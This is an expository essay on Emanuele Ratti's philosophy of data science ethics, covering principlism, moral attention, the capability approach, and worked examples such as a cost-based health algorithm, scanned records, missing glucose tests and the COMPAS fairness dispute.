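# Emanuele Ratti on the moral responsibilities of data scientists and AI practitioners

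## Why Ratti thinks ethical principles are not enough

Emanuele Ratti is a philosopher of science and technology who writes on the ethics of data science and artificial intelligence (AI). In papers since 2020, many co-written, he argues that ordinary technical decisions in machine learning affect how other people can live, and that the people making them need trained moral perception as well as principles to comply with. The University of Bristol's *Dr Emanuele Ratti* page lists him as a Senior Lecturer in the Department of Philosophy. He took his doctorate at the European School of Molecular Medicine in Milan, in a programme that placed philosophers in biomedical laboratories, and later worked at the University of Notre Dame and Johannes Kepler University Linz. He also has a master's degree in the philosophy of information from the University of Hertfordshire, where his supervisor was Luciano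 Floridi. Floridi co-wrote a leading list of ethical principles for AI, the kind of list whose limits Ratti writes about.

His subject is the work of data scientists, a term that here covers anyone whose regular work is to prepare or analyse data or to build models from it, machine learning engineers included. Ratti and Mark Graves (2021), in *Cultivating Moral Attention*, divide a data science project into seven stages:

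1. understanding and defining the problem
2. acquiring the data
3. understanding and preparing the data
4. analysing the data and building a model
5. validating and interpreting the model
6. communicating and deploying the results
7. evaluating feedback on the solution

The order is a simplification, since teams often have to return to earlier stages. Most of the technical effort goes into stages 3 to 5, while the others depend more on the field and the social setting. Ratti and Graves take their worked examples from stage 3, where someone has to decide what to do about missing values, duplicates and outliers. They chose this stage because writers on ethics had largely ignored it. They think this was probably because it seems to raise no moral questions for anyone who starts from general principles.

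### The case for principles

When Ratti took up AI ethics, work in the field usually started from general principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 public–private initiatives that had stated principles or values. Philosophers call this approach principlism. It judges conduct by a short list of widely shared principles, and it comes from biomedical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four.

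Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, make the best case for it. They feared that with so many lists available, companies and others could pick whichever principles they liked. So they compared the 47 principles in six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration. All 47 fitted under five headings, four of which were the principles of biomedical ethics. Beneficence means that AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet. Non-maleficence means that it should not do harm, for instance by invading privacy. Autonomy means that people can choose which decisions to hand to a machine and can take them back. Justice covers sharing benefits and avoiding unfair discrimination.

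The fifth principle, explicability, was new. It combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). Floridi and Cowls thought AI needed it because a small fraction of humanity builds systems that change the lives of almost everyone else, and the other four principles are of little use if nobody can tell what a system is doing or whom to hold to account.

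The agreement among the six documents has some value. They came from bodies as different as a House of Lords committee and an engineers' association, and a shared list of principles lets people who disagree about moral theory argue about the same things. Governments could use the list too. A European Commission expert group largely adopted the framework for its guidelines on trustworthy AI, and those guidelines influenced an OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries. Floridi was a member of the expert group, so this is not quite independent endorsement. Floridi and Cowls admit that people mean different things by the same principle, and that their sample includes no document from outside global initiatives and Western liberal democracies. They offer the five principles as an architecture for laws, rules, technical standards and best practices, which helps legislators and professional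 bodies but only indirectly helps someone cleaning a data set.

### Daily work and the classroom

In *What Does It Mean to Embed Ethics in Data Science?* (2020), Louise Bezuidenhout and Ratti use the word macroethics for ethics that works through general principles and large public cases and mainly serves policy and regulation. Writing for people who teach ethics to data science students, they complain that macroethics is hard to apply to daily tasks and, partly for that reason, hard to teach.

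Teachers like to use public cases such as the scandal over US elections involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to Bezuidenhout and Ratti, many such cases describe only what companies and governments did. When individuals do appear, they are acting in bad faith or facing a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to use a platform at all. Students learn not to steal, harm people or violate their privacy, which most of them had no plans to do, and everything else seems to be the responsibility of corporations and governments.

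Fairness can be interpreted in several ways, some of them incompatible, and a data scientist who is given only the principle does not know which interpretation to build into a model. General principles are also not adapted to the different jobs in the field, although data engineers and data analysts make quite different decisions.

Bezuidenhout and Ratti base their argument about teaching on what happened in medicine. Paul Komesaroff complained in 1995 that bioethics presented its topics as dilemmas with a fixed set of options, which favoured extreme subjects such as euthanasia. Twenty years later, Robert Truog and colleagues made a similar point about teaching cases that come from media controversies. Both wanted doctors to attend to microethics, the ethics of a profession's small, routine decisions. For example, a doctor who says "condition" instead of "disease" may give the patient a less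 frightening idea of the illness. No ethics committee would discuss this choice of word, but it has moral weight because how people understand their illness affects what they then plan and do with their lives.

Bezuidenhout and Ratti want to bring this idea to data science, though they admit that it fits imperfectly. Unlike a doctor with a patient in the room, a data scientist often has no particular person in mind, and the daily actions are more banal.

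Their evidence for this diagnosis is limited. To show that principles are hard to apply, they mostly quote other scholars who report the same difficulty, such as Jessica Morley and colleagues, who describe a large gap between principles and practice. To show that principles are hard to teach, they rely on the medical parallel and a list of existing courses. Neither shows what people do after learning principles. They do cite one experiment that bears on this.

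### A test of a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years of experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and had a link to the full text. They all then read 11 short scenarios, most drawn from questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

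The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or for professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

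This result counts against the idea that a written code changes behaviour by itself, but it does not show that codes have no effect. The groups were small enough that the researchers would usually have missed a shift of ten percentage points. They measured only what people said they would do, and earlier studies in other fields had produced mixed results. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. Nobody in the experiment received the moral training that Ratti favours, so the result is not evidence that such training works.

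A side finding is awkward for Bezuidenhout and Ratti, who consider scandals inadequate as teaching material. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen story in the scenario, and none of them was willing to write the software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Recognising a famous scandal was therefore associated with better answers, while the code of ethics made no difference. This is only a correlation, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The finding also partly fits Bezuidenhout and Ratti's view, because they think scandals can teach people to avoid obvious wrongs, and faking an emissions test is an obvious wrong.

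### From principles to rules

Bezuidenhout and Ratti say that principles are hard to apply partly because people expect them to work like rules. They borrow a comparison from the philosophers Matt Zwolinski and David Schmidtz, who liken a rule to a trump card and a principle to a weight. "Never open a patient's record without authorisation" is a rule, and it settles the matter whenever it applies. Privacy is a principle. It counts against linking two hospital databases, while the benefit to patients counts in favour, so somebody has to judge which matters more and cannot then say that the principle left no choice.

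One response to the gap between principles and practice is to specify exactly what each principle requires and at which point in a project. Hagendorff (2020) observed in *AI virtues* that AI ethics took this practical turn without giving up its principled approach or that approach's shortcomings. Ratti and Graves build on his observation, and think that specifying principles in this way turns them into rules and makes the problem worse.

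As an invented example, suppose a hospital group wants its data scientists to respect privacy and, to leave them in no doubt about what to do, instructs them to delete the postcode from every patient record in stage 3.

The instruction requires no judgment, so a data scientist can follow it without thinking about privacy. If she removes the postcodes, nobody has a reason to ask whether she understands what they could reveal. Ratti and Graves call this mindless compliance. They consider it a fundamental flaw because it doesn't improve a person's character or prepare them to act well without instructions. A reviewer of their paper objected that people who follow a rule still take responsibility for following it. Ratti and Graves agree, but reply that these people no longer have to decide what to do, which is a large part of responsibility.

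Ratti and Graves also argue, drawing on a 2018 work by Kelly, that principles leave loopholes. If being ethical means following the wording of a rule, a colleague who deletes the postcodes but keeps the name of each patient's local clinic has done nothing wrong, even though the clinic reveals the neighbourhood almost as well. The hospital group can add clinics to the list, but people may then turn to another field, which must be added too. As the rules grow, applying them sometimes takes legal training, and data scientists come to experience ethics as an outside constraint on their work, which some find alienating.

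Even a long list of rules cannot cover every possible situation. A team that wants to find neighbourhoods with poor access to care, for example, needs the postcodes that the rule has removed. Somebody must also decide which reading of a principle the rules should express. Ratti and Graves conclude that data scientists need abilities of their own, beginning with moral attention, the ability to notice that a technical decision matters ethically and to imagine its effects on other people. They want to keep compliance but stop treating it as the whole of ethics.

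The last step is the hardest to dispute, though it proves only that rules need a supplement. The claim about mindlessness is psychological, and Ratti and Graves offer no measurements to support it. The opposite could even be true, since a data scientist who knows that a rule covers the obvious cases may have more patience for the strange ones.

### A later defence of principles

By 2025 Ratti was defending principlism against the charge that nobody can apply it. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, a preprint that he last revised in August of that year, separates the functional characteristics of an AI system, meaning its tasks and goals, from its structural ones, meaning the training data, the learning procedure, the resulting model and the standards that practitioners follow in putting these together. He then defines three kinds of AI ethics:

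- Ethics and AI studies how the tasks and goals of AI systems relate to moral commitments that already exist outside them. Does an opaque system undermine public trust? The work calls for law and for moral and political philosophy, and very little technical knowledge.
- Ethics in AI studies how to build systems whose structure reflects given ethical or political commitments. Its typical products are privacy techniques and mathematical measures of fairness, and its practitioners need to know AI and how companies work.
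- Ethics of AI studies how AI systems and the communal practices around them shape each other. A communal practice, an idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is a cooperative activity such as medicine or education, with its own standards of excellence and goals that its members value for their own sake. A typical question is what AI does to the relation between doctor and patient.

Principlism mostly belongs to Ethics and AI. Critics such as Luke Munn, who called AI principles meaningless and toothless, fault it for giving engineers nothing to implement. Ratti calls this complaint misplaced because the critics are judging Ethics and AI by the goal of Ethics in AI. He says they would be right if someone working on Ethics in AI proposed something equally vague.

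Ratti has two reasons for thinking that vagueness suits principles. First, the principles of biomedical ethics go back to the Belmont Report, a US document of the late 1970s on research with human subjects, which stated them broadly so that people who disagreed about particular cases could still agree on something. Second, principles differ from rules, a distinction for which he cites his own paper with Graves. In his view, anyone who complains that a principle does not say what to do is asking it to be a rule. He compares principles to the provisions of a constitution, which give a general orientation and leave communities to work out specific standards.

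Ratti also argues that principlism does not depend on an analogy between medicine and AI development. Mittelstadt had objected that the two fields are too different for the principles of one to suit the other. Ratti accepts this as a criticism of the analogy, but says that Beauchamp and Childress derive their principles from a common morality that applies to everyone, including people who build AI systems. This defence works only if such a common morality exists, a claim that Ratti attributes to Beauchamp and Childress but does not argue for.

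This argument reverses part of the 2020 paper, in which Bezuidenhout and Ratti criticized macroethics for giving little guidance in concrete situations and cited Morley and colleagues in support. In 2025 Ratti cites the same work as an example of this complaint, which he now considers misplaced. He mentions the 2020 paper only as a contribution to teaching, and does not say that he once made the complaint himself.

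The retreat is smaller than it looks, though. In 2020 the two authors criticized macroethics only as the "sole means of ethics instruction", and said that microethics and macroethics complement each other. They had also already noticed that people wrongly expect principles to be like rules, which is the premise of the later defence. Nothing in the 2025 paper suggests that a course on principles alone would prepare anyone for stage 3 of a project, and in it Ratti still speaks warmly of teaching ethics inside technical courses.

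Ratti's 2025 paper is harder to reconcile with the one he wrote with Graves in 2021. He now says that communities should distil principles into standards and benchmarks, and he quotes with approval a passage that adds rules to the list. This is close to the conversion he and Graves had warned against. He also leans towards a division of labour in which specialists in Ethics and AI choose the commitments and specialists in Ethics in AI build them into systems, whereas he and Graves wanted data ethics to come from practising data scientists rather than outside experts. The two positions are compatible if there is a difference between a profession arriving at a rule through argument and an employee being handed one. But that defence depends heavily on whether data scientists take part in the argument, and Ratti says little about this in the 2025 paper.

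## Moral attention in everyday technical work

Ratti and Graves think data scientists, like anyone else, acquire moral abilities much as they acquire technical skills, by practising under the guidance of someone more experienced. They take the comparison from the philosopher Julia Annas, who in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) likens virtuous people to skilled pianists and athletes. In virtue ethics, a virtue is a stable and reliable character trait, acquired through practice, that makes someone good at living with others.

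Annas thinks that an expert has to give learners reasons as well as an example to copy, because a learner who understands the reasons can handle situations that the expert never showed her. Suppose a new data scientist sees a senior colleague delete every patient record that lacks a blood test. If she merely copies him, she will do the same in her next project, but if he explains that he first checked which patients this would remove, and why that mattered, she can make the same check on data he has never seen.

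The comparison has limits. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, mention one that goes back to Aristotle. We can judge a skilled person's product on its own, but whether an act is virtuous also depends on the state of the person who does it. They think this matters little for teaching. The lack of feedback on moral mistakes is a bigger problem for teachers. Faulty code often crashes or gives absurd results, so the learner finds out, but a data scientist who leaves a group of patients out of a data set gets no error message and will probably never meet those patients. Ratti and Graves warn that unguided practice can reinforce bad habits, so moral training seems to need good guides even more than technical training does.

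### The missing exemplars

Those guides, or exemplars, are hard to find. In 2021 Ratti and Graves admitted that they knew of no tradition of data scientists who teach ethics as part of the technical work. They thought moral philosophers could at least help by asking questions. A year earlier, Bezuidenhout and Ratti had been more hopeful, suggesting that newcomers could find exemplars among the leaders of online coding communities, who are easy to approach. These leaders may well show newcomers how to write and share code responsibly, but it is less clear that they discuss how deleting patients' records affects the patients.

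Practice can start without ideal exemplars. In *Character comes from practice*, Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024) describe exercises from the CODATA-RDA summer schools, two-week courses for early-career researchers at which both teach. After a module on GitHub, a site for sharing code, students learn that it restricts accounts in countries under US sanctions. They vote on whether this is a reason not to use the site, and then discuss the result. In another exercise, on drawing charts in the programming language R, students consider what could go wrong if they lack the training or have to finish quickly. Later in the course, they discuss how to identify mentors and exemplars in their own workplaces.

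The GitHub exercise closely resembles the teaching material that the same two authors criticised in 2020, since it starts from a yes-or-no choice about using a platform. The exercise on charts suits their theory better, because students will draw charts in a hurry throughout their careers. It is unknown whether either exercise changes what students later do. Gavornik and Podroužek note in *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment* that virtue-based approaches to AI ethics still lack empirical evaluation.

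### Why attention comes first

Ratti and his co-authors begin the training with moral attention, an idea they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They start there because they think people can't exercise other virtues until somebody notices a moral problem. A courageous data scientist might be willing to argue with her manager over an unfair decision, but she won't question the deletion of incomplete records if she thinks of it as housekeeping.

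Ratti and his collaborators have become more modest about what kind of ability moral attention is. In 2020 Bezuidenhout and Ratti named it as one of "two main virtues" that data scientists should cultivate. The other was the appropriate extension of moral concern, which means working out who deserves consideration besides a system's immediate users. In 2021 Ratti and Graves called moral attention a moral ability that falls short of a full virtue. They explained that a virtue helps a person to reason, choose and act, while moral attention may help only with reasoning. The change was not yet firm, because Graves and Ratti still called it a virtue in *Microethics for healthcare data science* (2021).

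By 2024 the language was more cautious again. Bezuidenhout and Ratti wrote that a short course can produce only "proto-virtues", which may become virtues with more practice. Their summer schools have five hours of formal ethics teaching. Ferdman and Ratti described moral attention as a "perspectival sensibility", an educated way of seeing technical objects from a moral point of view. In a short statement that refers back to their paper, they list it among "skills, or proto-virtues".

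These papers give two different reasons for the demotion. The 2024 papers cite a shortage of time, which a longer course could fix. The 2021 reason concerns the ability itself. If moral attention only helps people to reason, more practice will make them better at noticing but no more likely to act. Ratti and Graves left the question of which other virtues to add for another article, so their proposal as it stands is a theory of how to begin a moral education. *Coding with character (2026)* begins similarly but draws on a different philosopher, Iris Murdoch, using her idea of "unselfing" to help data scientists see the world justly.

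### Which effects count

Almost everything people do affects somebody, so data scientists could not finish routine tasks such as cleaning a data set if they tried to notice every effect. Ratti and Graves narrow the range of effects to look for by using the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced to compare how well people's lives are going and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further.

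The capability approach separates what people actually do or are, which Sen calls functionings, from what they could choose to do or be. A fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but the fasting person's freedom to eat makes her situation very different. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something one has reason to value.

Not every freedom deserves protection (the ability to become a hitman does not), so Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

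- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation, which includes relationships with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Ratti and Graves consider a technical act ethically relevant when it affects at least one of these capabilities for the people the data describe. In medicine, they focus on health. Following the health researcher Jennifer Prah Ruger, they take health to include both a person's physical condition and their ability to pursue their own health goals.

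A resource does not give everyone the same capability. In the standard example, a bicycle helps a person in the Netherlands get around and meet friends but is of little use in a desert. Conditions called conversion factors determine whether a person can turn a resource into something she can do or be. They may be personal, such as being able to read; social, such as norms about what girls may do; or environmental, such as climate and distance.

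Ratti and Graves (2025) present the current version of the proposal in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They ask which conversion factors an AI system's designers assume people have, and how the design deals with those assumptions. One of their examples is a company that uses health records to choose diabetes patients for a meal delivery service. If the company assumes that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the service will not help patients without secure housing. If it measures success by patients' home glucose tests, it also assumes a level of health knowledge that few people have.

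### Is the list paternalistic?

Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), who study the design of technology, criticized the philosopher Nussbaum's list of what matters in every human life as expert-led and perfectionist. They preferred a version based on Sen, in which the people affected discuss what matters to them.

The idea of a capability answers the worry about forcing people to live in a certain way. Someone who can afford and reach healthy food but prefers to live on crisps still has the capability, and nobody has to make her change her diet. But this doesn't explain why these ten freedoms are the ones to protect.

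In 2021 Ratti and Graves also answered that objection. They used Nussbaum's list of capabilities only to prompt data scientists to notice effects, took no position on her claim that the capabilities rest on human dignity, and left data scientists to judge whether an effect was good or bad. This is a reasonable defence of a training exercise. A teacher can add what the list leaves out, although students may overlook whatever nobody has thought to add.

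The 2021 defence, which relied on neutrality, fits the 2025 paper less well. In the later paper, Ratti and Graves call an AI tool ethically controversial when it affects capabilities negatively, and they use Nussbaum's idea of dignity to explain why the central capabilities matter. They allow people to add to the list of central capabilities, but on their reading nobody can remove one without violating human dignity. Because the list now helps to determine what counts as harm, they need to defend its contents, and they can no longer do so by appealing to neutrality.

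### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

The best-known case in these papers comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a commercial algorithm that large US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Tools of this type covered roughly 200 million people. The algorithm used information such as diagnoses, medication, insurance type and past costs to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

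Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and heart disease. One has good insurance and sees a specialist every month, at a cost of $12,000 a year. The other lives two bus rides from the nearest clinic, seldom goes, and costs $3,000 a year. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will give the first patient a much higher score, so she gets the extra help, although the second patient may need it more.

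Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. It did not use race as an input, and its scores looked unbiased when checked against spending, but the researchers found the bias when they compared the scores with the patients' health.

Ratti and Graves interpret this as a mistake about conversion factors. Spending is a good sign of illness only among people who can get care when they are ill. In the United States, getting care depends on things like insurance, a stable income and living near a clinic. By using cost to stand for need, the designers assumed that all patients had similar access.

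That explains the mistake well, but Ratti and Graves overstate their case when they say the algorithm performed well only for people with certain conversion factors in place. Access varies by degree, and people also spend less on care for other reasons, such as distrust of doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias without any theory of capabilities, by comparing the scores with a better measure of health. The theory might help designers avoid the mistake by prompting them to ask "Who can be ill without costing much?" before they choose what to predict. But an explanation written after the study can't show that designers would have asked this.

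In 2025 Ratti and Graves built such questions into an internal audit with four steps. The developers document how they built the system, and software flags passages that may concern conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then study those passages and discuss possible changes with the developers. This makes it less likely that a problem will go unnoticed because one person is distracted. But auditors and software now do much of the noticing, whereas the 2021 paper called for data scientists to learn to do it themselves.

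### The scanned records

The main example in Ratti and Graves's 2021 paper is a project that uses health records to study the social conditions of patients with diabetes or heart disease. About 80% of the records export cleanly from an electronic system. The other 20% are scans or faxes that software has to convert into text, which is slow and leaves gaps and errors. A sensible data scientist with a deadline might put the scans aside and start with the clean records.

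Ratti and Graves ask why some of the records are scans. If the scans come mostly from small clinics in underserved neighbourhoods, the project will lose many of the patients whose social conditions it was meant to study. The invented numbers below show how large the effect could be.

| Records | Patients | From underserved areas | Share from underserved areas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
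| Scanned | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

Without the scans, the project loses 60% of its patients from underserved areas but only 10% of everyone else. The share of patients from underserved areas therefore falls from 20% to 10%, even though nobody involved has made a decision about poor neighbourhoods.

A statistician could bring the group back to 20% of the total by counting each of the 800 remaining patients as 2.25 people, but these patients go to clinics with electronic records and may differ from the 1,200 who do not. If the clinics that send faxes also have long waiting times, weighting the clean records will not show this. Ratti and Graves therefore want the data scientist to compare the two sets of records on things like income, employment and access to clinics before leaving one out.

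In 2025 Ratti and Graves gave a real example of the preference for tidy data. They quoted the developers of MEDomics, a system for organising health data, who said that they had selected patients with "high-quality data", meaning plentiful, continuous and complete records. The choice seems natural, but Ratti and Graves do not show that it excluded people from poorer areas in that project.

Suppose the data scientist now knows where the scans come from. She could process all 2,000 and delay a tool that could help other patients, process a sample, or release the tool with a warning about which patients it leaves out. The method helps her notice this choice, but it doesn't settle which option is right.

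Ratti and Graves accept this. In 2021 they said that they were not using capabilities to decide which action is best. They leave that question to deliberation with the people affected. Graves and Ratti add that even data scientists who could foresee every effect might disagree. For example, data scientists can tune a search for patients with heart disease to return fewer healthy people by mistake or to miss fewer sick ones, but improving one often makes the other worse. Two people may agree on who gains and who loses from each setting and still choose differently because they weigh the losses differently.

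This is a fair defence of a method for noticing things, but it is awkward for Ratti and Graves, who complained that principles give too little guidance. In 2025 they raised this objection themselves, asking whether they had replaced one vague framework with another that has "a much heavier theoretical background". They answered that conversion factors give practitioners something concrete to look for. "Do these patients live near a clinic?" is easier to answer than "Is this just?", so the method is better than a bare principle for finding a problem, though not for deciding what to do about it.

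### Missing glucose tests

Missing data are a harder case, because the data scientist has to work out why something is absent. In another example from 2021, Ratti and Graves imagine a programme that helps diabetes patients to get nutritious food. To see whether it works, the organisers want participants who regularly have their blood glucose tested. Some patients have few test results, and the right way to treat the gaps depends on their cause. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, following Donald Rubin's work from 1976:

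- Data are missing completely at random when the gaps have nothing to do with the patients. A laboratory might drop a tray of samples, for instance. The remaining results are fewer but still representative.
- Data are missing at random when other recorded information accounts for the gaps. Perhaps one insurer pays for four tests a year and another for only one. If the records name the insurer, and patients of the same insurer miss tests for reasons unrelated to their glucose levels, the data scientist can correct for the difference.
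- Data are missing not at random when the gaps are connected with the missing values themselves, even after she has taken the recorded information into account. Patients without a car may miss tests and also struggle to reach a shop that sells fresh food, which raises their blood glucose. If the records do not mention cars, the available results will make the patients as a whole look healthier than they are.

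Mishandling missing test results can cause large errors. In a hypothetical case, 200 patients have results averaging 140 milligrams per decilitre, and another 100 without results would have averaged 170. The true average is 150, but a data scientist who fills the gaps with the average of the tested patients will report 140. If she drops the untested patients instead, the programme may exclude the people who have the most trouble getting good food.

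She cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether data are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on the missing values. Ratti and Graves suggest comparing patients who have many tests with those who have few. If the two groups have similar health conditions, incomes and access to care, she can treat the gaps as missing at random. If access might be the cause, she can look for more information, such as the travel time to a clinic by public transport or the distance to a large grocery shop. This is good advice, but she still cannot be certain, because the groups may differ in ways nobody recorded.

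A careful statistician would ask most of these questions without knowing Nussbaum's work, and Ratti and Graves concede that attention to social or political factors might uncover some of the same problems. They chose an example in which good ethics also improves the statistics, since the organisers of a food programme want to know who lacks food. But they also mention that a company could use the same methods to find the patients whose care costs most and spend less on them. A data scientist could handle every missing value correctly and produce an excellent model that leaves those patients worse off. Ratti and Graves say only that moral attention may help her limit the harm or find a creative solution.

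## Whether technical choices in machine learning depend on values

Ratti thinks that many of data scientists' technical choices are value-laden, meaning that evidence and logic do not settle them, so they rest on or promote some judgement of what matters. If evidence and logic did settle every technical question, data scientists would have little use for moral attention, because they would only need to find the right answer. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who study values in science that science cannot be free of them. Machine learning can look like an exception because a computer fits the model.

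### The argument from induction

*Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (Ratti 2026) discusses supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples and then labels new cases. This is induction, so it faces a problem that David Hume made famous. Even if every apple cut open so far has had seeds, it does not follow that the next one will. To predict anything, we have to assume that nature is uniform, so that the future will resemble the past. But this assumption is too vague to use alone, because tomorrow could resemble today in some ways, such as having blue skies, and differ in others, such as having seedless apples.

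The same problem arises for a program that has to tell French bulldogs from Boston terriers by height and weight. One rule might draw a straight line that perfectly separates the 200 dogs in the training data. Another might memorise those 200 dogs and label every other dog a terrier. Neither makes a mistake on the training data, but they will classify many new bulldogs differently. Counting errors on the 200 dogs gives no reason to prefer either rule, so the builder has to restrict the rules the program can choose from.

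Philosophers call such restrictions canons of inductive inference. Ratti uses the term for any choice that shapes the final model, including the choice of data, features, algorithm and performance measure. He borrows much of this argument from *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, in which Johnson concludes that values affect even the internal design of a learning program. Ratti prefers the word "canons" because it leaves open whether a given restriction has anything to do with morality.

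### What "value-laden" can mean

People who call a technical choice value-laden may be making any of three claims:

- The evidence did not force the choice.
- The choice has effects that matter morally.
- Somebody made the choice on moral grounds.

A choice that the evidence leaves open can have effects without having a moral motive. Ward illustrates this in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* with a scientist who flips a coin to choose between two equally well-supported options. The scientist has no moral motive for picking that option, but its effects are the same as if she had thought about it for a week. Some philosophers reply that her values led her to use the coin, perhaps because she wanted to save time. Ward points out that this still gives the scientist no moral motive for choosing one option over the other, and also thinks that a person who flips a coin has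 given up on justifying the result.

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same person.

Ratti defines "value-laden" broadly enough that a technical choice can be value-laden without being morally important. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he calls technical choices value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics we find desirable in a system. Many of these are what he calls cognitive values, such as accuracy. For example, a builder who wants a program that uses few resources must decide whether to measure elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data, which is a judgement about what matters but hardly a moral one.

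### Choosing what to predict

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. A team building such a score has to define reoffending using something in the records, and arrests are an obvious candidate.

Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 released prisoners, and 300 in each district commit another crime. Police catch half of the 300 in the district they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other, so the records show 150 new arrests in the first and 75 in the second. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate released prisoners in the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky, although they commit crimes at the same rate. Making the model more accurate will not fix this, because its predictions already match the arrests. Using arrests to measure crime resembles the mistake of using the cost of care to measure the need for it.

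The evidence does not require the team to use arrests, and the effects on people in the heavily patrolled district could be serious. But the team may have had no moral view about policing and used arrests simply because they were in the database.

### Choosing the data

Some choices about data raise no obvious moral issue. Ratti describes a 2002 study by Down and Hubbard, who trained a program to find the places in mammalian DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. They discarded the sequences on human chromosome 22 and those with fewer than 500 bases available before the starting point. They did not explain why, though researchers often set part of their data aside for testing. The decision affected the model, but it is hard to see how it could have wronged anyone.

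When the data are about people, the choice can do harm, as with the scanned health records. Ratti describes two kinds of judgement that the builder has to make with such data. One is to specify what a vague aim such as representativeness means, since a data set can be representative by income, ethnicity or type of equipment. The other is to choose between aims that conflict, such as having representative data and having complete data.

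This contrast matters for the argument from induction, which applies equally to DNA and to patients. In both cases the data fit many models and somebody has to narrow the options. If only one case raises a moral issue, the need to narrow the options cannot be the reason. The cases differ in their effects on people. Genomics can have such effects too, for instance when a program that looks for cancer-causing mutations misses one in a patient.

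### Choosing a fair score

The best-known dispute about model design concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled low risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, a property statisticians call calibration.

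An invented example shows how both sides could be right. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score means a 10% chance. In the first group 400 people reoffend, and in the second 200 do.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| High score, reoffend | 360 | 120 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 240 | 80 |
| Low score, reoffend | 40 | 80 |
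| Low score, do not reoffend | 360 | 720 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 40% | 10% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second.

The builder could try to reduce the share of non-reoffenders in the first group who get a high score from 40% to 10%. If she has no further information about these people, she could change three quarters of the group's high scores to low at random. Then 150 people keep a high score, and 60 of them will not reoffend, which is 10% of the group's 600 non-reoffenders. But 850 people now have a low score, and 310 of them will reoffend. A low score then means a 36% risk in the first group and a 10% risk in the second, so the scores are no longer calibrated. A better algorithm would make fewer mistakes, but it could not make the scores mean the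 same thing in both groups and also spread the mistakes equally between them, unless it predicted perfectly or the groups reoffended at the same rate.

Ratti and Russo (2024), in *Science and Values*, use the dispute to illustrate how values enter science, drawing on work by the philosophers Justin Biddle and Dasha Pruss. Developers must accept some errors to avoid others, and each definition of fairness involves a different choice about which errors to accept. Ratti and Russo cite a count of at least twenty definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

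None of this shows that Northpointe chose calibration on moral grounds, since it may just have followed custom. But if someone asks why 240 harmless people in the first group should have high scores, the company has to explain why this way of distributing mistakes is fair, which it cannot do with statistics alone. Ward argued in an earlier paper that claims about values and the risk of error are best understood as claims about what could justify a choice, and the COMPAS case fits that reading well.

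### Concepts and methods that promote values

Ratti and Russo also argue that science influences values. Concepts and methods can promote a value even if the people who use them do not hold it.

One of their examples is the concept of labour. Economists long left housework out of it, so policies based on their figures could ignore the people who did that work, mostly women, even if a particular economist had no opinion about women's place in society. Another is obesity. Researchers who count only biochemical causes will look for treatments for individuals, while those who also count social causes have a reason to consider regulating the food industry. In both cases the definition affects which policies seem to address the problem.

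Ratti and Russo make a similar argument about predicting crime. A court may punish people because they deserve it or to protect the public from future crimes. Ratti and Russo argue that machine learning favours protection, because protecting the public requires forecasts, which these tools provide. Biddle and Pruss had put more emphasis on the variables, such as family relationships or socioeconomic status. Ratti and Russo think that machine learning would still favour protection if the builders removed those variables. People who ask whether a tool is better than a judge usually mean better at predicting crime, so they no longer ask what the defendant deserves. Ratti and Russo add that a tool promotes this view of punishment but does not impose it, because judges can ignore the score.

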